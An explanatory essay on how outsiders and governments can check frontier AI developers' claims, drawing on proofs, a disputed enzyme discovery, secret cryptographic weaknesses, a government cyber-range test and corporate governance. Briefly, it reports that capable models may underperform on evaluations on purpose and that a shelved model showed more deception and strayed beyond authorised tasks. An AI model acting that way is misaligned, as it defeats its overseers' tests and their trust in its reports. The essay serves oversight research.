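# Whether an AI developer's breakthrough can be trusted to serve everyone, and how governments could check

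## What a breakthrough announcement asks people to believe

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People who work on AI policy call them frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the group of companies changes as the technology improves. These companies now announce discoveries as well as products, sometimes made with models that nobody outside the company can use. They also attach large promises to these announcements. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. The stakes of such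 a promise would be considerably higher with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text, code and other data through its computers, which adjust billions of internal numbers after each batch so that the model's next answers are slightly better. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so developers guard them closely, and an outsider without a copy can test the model only on the developer's terms.

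Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model, counted in single operations (FLOP). The word also covers the chips that do the calculation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that compute for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. That is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Unlike algorithms and data, halls full of chips are hard to copy and easy to see, and much of the argument about how to check developers depends on that difference.

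Now suppose a frontier developer announces that an unreleased model has designed a cheap cure for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and that the cure will be available worldwide. The company and the cure are invented. Anyone who takes the announcement at face value has accepted five separate claims:

1. The result is real.
2. The system that produced it is safe.
3. The company has left out nothing important.
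4. The company will use the system as it has promised.
5. The benefits will reach everyone.

Somebody with enough access could in principle check the claims about the result, the system and omissions, because the facts already exist, but the promises about use and benefits concern things that have not happened yet.

### The result is real

A claimed breakthrough can be easy or hard to check, depending on the kind of result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on AI-found attacks on encryption schemes, contrasts attacks that run in a few hours with subtle speed-ups. The finder of an attack that runs in a few hours can share the code, and anyone can watch it recover the secret keys. For a subtle speed-up, a computer may be able to check a formal proof, but experts often still have to confirm that the proof is about the right statement.

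A cure would be among the slowest of the promised benefits to arrive. On the day of the announcement, the invented company has a drug candidate, and most candidates fail. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, says that a candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval and that 8 percent succeed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He thinks AI could cut the time to seven or eight years and perhaps double the success rate, though animal tests and human trials will not get much shorter. Based on the industry's record, the cure has roughly a one-in-twelve chance of reaching a pharmacy, and somewhat better odds if he is right about AI.

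The evidence would come from clinical investigators, who run controlled trials, and drug regulators, who judge those trials. Neither group needs to trust the AI developer. Regulators may require different amounts of evidence, however, which matters when the promise is worldwide. BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* (2026) describes a new default under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve a novel drug on one adequate, well-controlled trial. It cautions that other countries' norms and the expectations of those who pay for medicines may differ.

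If the trial succeeds and the regulators are satisfied, the first claim is about as settled as medicine allows. But nobody will have learned anything about the drug's price, which countries can buy it, or what else the model can design.

### The system is safe

The trial tested the drug but not the model, and a model that knows enough biology to design a cure might also help someone design a weapon. Evidence about that risk comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. The developer runs most of them. Government bodies run others, chiefly the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems before release that developers then fixed.

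Such tests are conclusive only when testers get dangerous help out of a model. If they fail, the testers may not have tried hard enough, and Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will be more likely to underperform on purpose.

Safety also depends on the setting. The invented model might be safe enough for forty company biologists to use on an isolated network, but not as a service open to millions of strangers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It recommends that developers give reviewers the claims, the arguments that link them, enough detail to judge the tests, and a description of the deployment that covers who gets access, which tools and networks the system can reach, and who supervises it.

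People must also trust that the tested model is the one in use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) addresses a similar question for agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools. To show that the agent in service is the documented one, an operator needs run records whose identifiers match the current versions of the model, its tools and its controls. Developers change all of these frequently. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

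### Nothing important has been left out

An announcement can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate, if it omits the fact that matters most to most readers. In 2026, the start-up Radical Numerics reported that a patient with a drug-resistant infection had received a treatment based on viruses its AI had helped design, and that the viruses had eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. According to IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?*, the company did not disclose what happened to the patient, citing confidentiality agreements and privacy.

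A developer that withholds information may be acting in good faith. Patients have a right to privacy, and when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they withheld their methods to avoid helping attackers. But outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone whether a developer has a good reason for withholding information or merely finds it convenient. In the tuberculosis case, the missing information might include failed candidates, a side effect in an early animal study, or a second project in which the same model designed something the company would rather not discuss.

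Most of what the public knows about frontier models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new releases. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) treats these as voluntary reporting, which lasts as long as the companies consent to it. Better evidence of what the reports omit would have to come from people who can see the developer's internal records, such as employees willing to speak up, auditors with access to confidential files, or embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

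Even they face a harder job here than with the other factual claims, because they have to establish that something does not exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks in checking AI rules. One is to confirm that the activity a party has reported is what the party says it is. The other is to confirm that there is no undeclared activity, which means searching for data centres and chips that nobody has reported. Auditors of a single company face a smaller version of the same problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 the researchers judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

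### The developer will use it as promised

No laboratory test can show what a company will decide in the future. An auditor could read the board minutes, interview the staff and establish that the invented company sincerely intends to keep its model for medical work and sell the cure at cost. But the board could change its mind next year, or new investors could replace its members. People can only infer what the company will do from how it and similar companies have behaved, and from what it stands to gain.

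AI developers' record is mixed. Baker and colleagues list cases, mostly from press reports, in which leading AI companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers or rushed products out. But developers have also let government testers examine their systems before release and acted on the findings, though no law required all of them to.

Incentives are easier to see, partly because the companies describe them openly. Friar wrote in January 2026 that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and agreements based on intellectual property would "share in the value created". The Information reported that Friar suggested at a Davos panel that OpenAI might take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology. After some alarm, OpenAI's Kevin Weil said this meant partnerships with large organisations, not a claim on individual users'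 discoveries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. Such arrangements are not improper, but they mean that a developer with a cure may have a financial interest in its price.

Anthropic has made a promise similar to the invented one. In July 2026 it said it would start its own early-stage programmes for diseases that drugmakers neglect because they are unprofitable. An executive credited the decision to its status as a public-benefit company, a legal form that lets it weigh the public good against profit (WTOP News, *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool, plans its own studies*, 2026). By November the company had sold shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* described it as needing to show investors growth and profits, with cures for disease as part of the plan. The legal form allows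 the company to be generous but doesn't commit it to a price or a list of countries. Altman and Pachocki themselves call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape".

### The benefits will reach everyone

A drug can succeed in a trial and still be far from benefiting everyone. Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection from the US company Gilead, prevents HIV infection. AI developers had no part in it, but the case has the same sequence of trial, price and promise. Collins's *Lenacapavir approved as long-acting injectable PrEP in the US* reports that in one large trial nobody who received the injection caught HIV, compared with 16 people in the group on pills. The US list price is $28,218 a year. A study covered in HIVMA's *HIV Preventive Treatment Could Be Sold for One Thousandth* (2025) estimated that a generic version could cost about $25 a year if five million people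 took it.

Contracts determined what happened next. In October 2024, eight months before US approval, Gilead signed royalty-free licences with six generic manufacturers to supply 120 poorer countries. The first generic doses reached Zambia in November 2026, priced at $40 per person per year. The Access to Medicine Foundation had expected generics within three years of the trial results, compared with the six or more years similar medicines usually take.

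Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru hosted trials of the drug but are not covered by the licences, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF (2026), has campaigned on this. In September 2026 Gilead agreed a separate supply route for 14 Latin American countries, including these four. MSF objects that the arrangement leaves the company in control of supply and does not reveal the price, according to Perfil's *En Latinoamérica, falta acceso a medicamentos esenciales para prevenir el VIH*. The trial data were the same in Lusaka and Lima, but the terms of access differed because of what Gilead had signed.

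This is how a binding rule can partly replace trust. A manufacturer with a licence can make and sell the drug even if Gilead's management later regrets the deal. A buyer needs to know whether the contract covers the case and whether someone will uphold it, but doesn't need to judge the company's sincerity. Some dependence on the company remains because Gilead chose the 120 countries. A licence also doesn't guarantee that clinics will have doses. MSF says that patients in Zimbabwe asked for the injection and learned that stocks had run out.

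Governments can also take the stronger step of issuing a compulsory licence, which World Trade Organization rules allow and which lets others make a patented product without the owner's consent. That might be enough for the invented cure. It would do little about the model, because a patent makes a drug's design public, while the developer keeps the model's weights secret.

### Verification and enforcement

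Verification is one of four terms that writers often confuse when arguing about how to hold developers to their claims. It means gathering and testing evidence that a claim is true or that someone is following a rule. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives examples ranging from checking that a child has brushed their teeth to checking that a nuclear-armed rival is keeping an arms control agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that an ideal scheme would let both sides keep their most important secrets, a condition that matters a good deal for AI.

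Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation to detect changes soon after they happen. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and reports how far others can rely on them. Enforcement is the response to a breach after it has been discovered.

Suppose the tuberculosis company signs a contract to charge no more than $40 per patient in 120 countries. A health ministry verifies the price by comparing its invoice with the contract, and monitors it by collecting prices from every clinic each month. Outside accountants audit the company by going through its sales records and supply agreements. Enforcement begins when a court awards damages or a government issues a compulsory licence.

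Keeping enforcement separate from verification is useful because either can fail alone. Inspectors may prove a breach that no one is able or willing to punish, or a breach may go undetected even though a court has the power to punish it. Baker and colleagues are wary of technical tools that would do both jobs, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. They also distinguish between complying with a rule and achieving its purpose. A verifier might confirm that a company trained a model with less than the permitted amount of compute, but the model could still be dangerous if the limit was set too high.

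### Who should do the checking

There are six main answers, and some of them can be combined:

- Trust developers that bind themselves with enforceable commitments and admit outside evaluators.
- Rely on the developer's home government, which already has legal authority over the company and can handle its secrets.
- Share control of the most powerful systems, so that no single company or government decides how to use them.
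- Create an international inspectorate on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.
- Have an international body certify that governments oversee their own developers properly, and leave inspection of the companies to those governments.
- Ban the most dangerous systems, superintelligence above all, at least until people know how to build them safely.

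## How recent announcements fared when outsiders checked them

Since late 2025, outsiders have had several chances to check AI developers' announcements. Their success depended more on what the developer let them see than on their own skill.

### Results anyone can check

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface could lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). They didn't need access to the model or trust in OpenAI, because a written proof contains all the evidence a trained reader needs to check it.

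Few people have that training, so developers have begun to release versions of their proofs that a computer can check. The usual tool is Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Once the program accepts a proof, an error could remain only in the core program, which is short enough for specialists to read, or in the statement of the theorem.

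In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published its own refutation, and together these proofs are unusually strong confirmation for a new theorem.

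The theorem's statement is usually the weaker point. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the author has declared them as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A correct proof that relies on such a subtraction may therefore mean something different from its English title.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* observes that many of the recent headline results in mathematics are easy to check. That is a good reason to believe those results, but not to be as confident in a company's claims about drugs or safety. An accepted proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much people helped, or what else the model can do.

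### Sound results, disputed credit

A developer can make a false announcement about correct proofs. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that he marks a problem "open" when he personally knows of no paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he did not know about. Weil deleted the post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the solutions already existed, though he still thought it useful that the model could find them.

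Bloom caught the mistake because he knew how his own list worked and the older papers were public. A proof checker would not have caught it, because the mistake was about who had solved the problems and when.

A dispute in biology has been harder to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the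 search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be true, since two groups that search similar data may well find the same thing. Outside laboratories can work out what the enzymes do, which nobody knew as of early October. The question of credit is harder for outsiders to check. The Copenhagen researchers can produce dated files to show when they made their finding, but Anthropic holds the instructions its staff gave the agents and the records of what went into Claude's training. An auditor with access to both sets of records might settle the question, but other biologists have only the two sides' statements.

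### Cryptographic weaknesses that only a few people may examine

The encryption that protects web traffic relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve methods use a different one-way problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued post-quantum standards to replace them. The most important standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

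Anthropic has twice published cryptographic findings in enough detail for others to judge them. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company released research on a theoretical quantum attack against the lattice standards. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that, before the release, the company had shown the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers.

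The panel concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the attack to work. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a panel member who works at IBM, gave that figure in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. IBM developed the algorithms behind the standards, so he has a stake in them, but Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its own report, and other cryptographers can redo the calculation.

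Different findings caused the alarm that week, and nobody has published them. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, issued a joint statement with two other agencies. They announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, but do not create an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and advised them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

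On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms.

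#### What people outside could work out

The best public confirmation came from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but he would not name them. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who made it to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His confirmation adds a second government's judgement, but it is weaker evidence than a second discovery would be, because outsiders do not know whether British experts worked through the mathematics themselves or relied on an American assessment.

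Everyone else had to make do with clues. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the main ones as they stood on 4 December:

- Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve methods were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
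- Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken".
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the official advice.

All of this evidence is uncertain. Valsorda's inference depends on which methods the NSA told operators to remove, but Matishak and Martin point out that the agency had never approved any of them for its most sensitive networks. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if it believed that RSA had failed at that size. NIST's statement of 3 December did not help much. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, but Soghoian thinks this assurance refers to the published lattice work and not to the secret findings.

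The word "broken" caused some of the confusion. Cryptographers call a method broken once an attack takes less effort than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry the attack out. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly eleven trillion years. Suppose, for illustration, that someone found an attack taking 2¹⁰⁰ steps. It would be about 270 million times faster, and any cryptographer would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years.

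Such a gap would explain how Whitehouse could call the discovery valid on the same day that experts told Geller they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). It would also fit VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), which reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. The size of the improvement matters more than anything else about the case, but it is secret.

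Official responses give a few more hints, but they conflict. NIST told organisations to hurry and promised an earlier date for retiring the older methods. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of 1 January 2031 for organisations to finish their highest-priority work. Whitehouse said that timetable was sufficient and that the discovery was broadly within the scenarios his agency had already considered, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

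#### The reported request to stop

The New York Times reported that the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency did not immediately respond to AFP. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies leave such work to tightly defined teams in close contact with the agency. VandeHei, who names no sources, adds that Google had reported similar but lesser progress, that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that it is unclear whether every company paused.

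The companies' joint statement suggests that they did not stop altogether. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Outsiders cannot tell what each company was asked to do, or whether it complied. If a government and a developer agree on a limit in private, nobody else can check that the developer keeps to it.

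#### Whether the secrecy is justified

The argument for withholding the methods is strong. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, and criminals and foreign intelligence services could use a published attack long before most organisations had finished. Some adversaries already store encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work and build on it, VandeHei reports, and the companies handle most of their own security. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

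Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. Attackers would learn where to look, but hospitals and banks would also learn which of their systems to replace first. Soghoian worries that without that information organisations will rush the upgrade and cause outages. He also objects to the NSA holding the secret. Its job includes breaking codes, many cryptographers distrust it, and only people with classified access can say whether it already knew of these weaknesses and kept quiet so it could use them. He understands that the experts who have seen the findings have promised not to discuss them.

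The companies' most awkward omission is the dates when they found the weaknesses. They say they reported them "promptly", but nobody can check that without the dates. There may be a security reason for withholding them, but the companies have not given one.

Cryptographers have a partial remedy for this sort of problem. A developer can run its full write-up through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, and publish only the fingerprint. If the write-up includes some random text to defeat guessing, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the attack. When the developer releases the write-up, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the same text existed on the day the fingerprint appeared. The joint statement contains no such fingerprint. Including one would stop a company from improving its story later, but it would not show when the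 work began or prove, before the write-up is released, that the attack works.

#### What a third country could confirm

Germany gives some idea of the position of a government outside the British and American exchange. On 3 December, its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended a rapid move to post-quantum encryption. It saw no immediate, large-scale danger to standard encryption methods, but could not rule out that AI would produce results, public or not, that endangered them (Presse Augsburg, *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*). German officials may have had private information, but the reason they gave was recent publications by AI companies and US security agencies (Deutschlandfunk, *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung*, 2026). The BSI assessed the general risk and did not confirm the discovery.

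A ministry in Kenya or Brazil that had received no classified briefing would be in much the same position. Its cryptographers could study the lattice papers and judge the post-quantum standards for themselves, but they could not determine which older methods had weakened, by how much, or whether anyone was already exploiting the flaw. The ministry would depend for those facts on two foreign governments whose intelligence services have an interest in reading its messages.

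It could still act sensibly, because the remedy is public and worth adopting anyway as a defence against quantum computers. It could also partly check OpenAI and Anthropic's promise to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Any computer that connects to a web server can find out which encryption methods the server supports, so people anywhere will be able to see whether the companies' public websites have switched, but not whether their internal systems have.

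### A government test of OpenAI's own risk rating

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity on the company's own scale, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI chose a high rating at some commercial cost, but outsiders still had reason to want an independent assessment, because a company that rates its own model is tempted to rate the risk low.

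AISI, the British institute, published an outside check on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for safely measuring how well a model attacks. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating.

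The test may somewhat overstate the danger these models pose to a real company, because no defenders were watching the network or responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the testers intended. The institute also ran the models with their misuse protections switched off. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, and it is relevant to what would happen if someone stole the weights, but it does not show how much of this ability an ordinary customer could use.

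Even with those reservations, this check was better than any the public had in the cryptography case. The institute ran the models itself and published its results along with the faults in its own test. It needed OpenAI's cooperation, as do private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Because the attack succeeded, the result is also conclusive, which a failure would not have been.

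### Which claims the checks reached

Of the five claims a developer asks people to accept in an announcement, outsiders were best able to check the first, that the result is real. The AISI test addressed the second, safety, by confirming a danger the developer had already admitted. Bloom was able to expose an important omission only because the missing facts were in public papers. None of these checks showed that a company would use its most powerful systems as promised or that everyone would benefit. The promise to upgrade encryption by mid-2027 is the only commitment in these cases that outsiders will be able to test even partly.

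| Case | What outside checkers had | Claim they reached | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance and machine-checked proofs | The complete argument | The result is real | How much people helped; what else the models can do |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | Published papers and Bloom's list | Something important was left out | Little of importance |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | Statements from both sides | None conclusively | What the enzymes do; how far people guided the search |
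| Published lattice attack | The papers, with early access for a review panel | The result is real, and impractical | Whether later work will improve it |
| Secret cryptographic weaknesses | Classified briefings for a few; public statements for the rest | The result is real, on the word of two governments | Which algorithms, how serious, when found, who paused |
| AISI test of two OpenAI models | The models, with misuse protections off | Safety, for one kind of danger | Performance against active defenders; what ordinary users can reach |

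## The case for trusting developers who bind themselves and admit outside evaluators

In each of these cases, the developer decided how much outsiders could see. Developers could change that themselves by making promises that would hurt them to break and by letting independent observers inside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest case for this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

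### The race to the top

Amodei claims that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices its builders make. If so, a careful company may do more good by building powerful systems than by staying out, provided its good conduct spreads. He calls this spread a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt a company's published safety techniques, and may have to match its practices to hire the best researchers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

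In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which promised stronger protections as its models became more dangerous. By February 2025 METR, a non-profit evaluator, could list safety policies from seven other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. But adopting a similar policy is easier than keeping to it, and if Anthropic loosens its rules, rivals that follow its lead may loosen theirs too.

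Amodei admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy of staying ahead despite many mistakes, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a commentary on the second essay, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe AI is possible, or why he expects to notice if it is not. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. If he is right, pulling other companies up to its standard does little to make up for a faster race to superintelligence. The two men disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and an auditor who proved Anthropic sincere would not settle that disagreement.

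OpenAI puts more weight on spreading the technology widely. Altman and Pachocki argue that concentrated power is fragile, and they set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Of their three goals, only automating research has a date. They think AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The promise of a personal AGI has no date, price or measure of success, so nobody could ever say that OpenAI had broken it.

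Neither company claims that its own promises are enough. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. Amodei wants legislation, and says nobody should treat self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution.

### Who can hold a company to its mission

A company's promise is more credible if outsiders can enforce it and the company cannot rewrite it alone. Mission statements usually meet neither condition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI judges whether that has happened and can rewrite the charter. Regulators and investors can sue over statements that mislead customers or shareholders, but it is hard to prove that a company never meant to benefit humanity.

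Both companies are also public-benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their founding documents state a public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the business affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Courts defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could have made. The board and a simple majority of the shareholders' votes can normally remove the public purpose.

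If the hypothetical tuberculosis company charged more for its cure than patients could afford, they could not sue it for neglecting its purpose. A large shareholder could, but winning would usually reduce the shareholder's own profit.

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and since 2019 the non-profit has controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff.

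When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 percent of the new public-benefit corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions that require the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety and security questions, and that let a committee of the foundation halt the release of a model. The attorneys general can go to court over these terms, so public officials can help hold OpenAI to its promise. The foundation could agree to change the arrangement, though OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of major changes in governance. One weakness is that the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves when the arrangement began, because nearly the same people sat on both boards.

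Anthropic gave outsiders a say over its board through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed that number to grow to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce its terms. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change them without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a fail-safe for an experimental design, but it also lets investors, if enough of them agree, remove a restraint meant for them.

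These structures affect who decides and what they must consider. They don't give outsiders a specific right like the one Gilead's licences gave six manufacturers to make its HIV drug.

### What developers gave up, and what they took back

Companies have sometimes held back products out of caution. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is decent evidence that OpenAI's standards constrain it somewhat, since it would have had a new product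 to sell if it had ignored them. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and judged the results. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger capabilities.

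Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not agreed to wait, so the delay may slow the field very little. It is valuable mainly as an example, and will matter much more if other developers copy it.

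Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts a public argument over whether such acts are typical of the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed reasons for doubt, including deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices: delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively, clashing with the US defence department, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public-benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial sacrifices, but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Outsiders can see what a company gave up but can't easily tell whether it would have done the same if the alternative had been more attractive.

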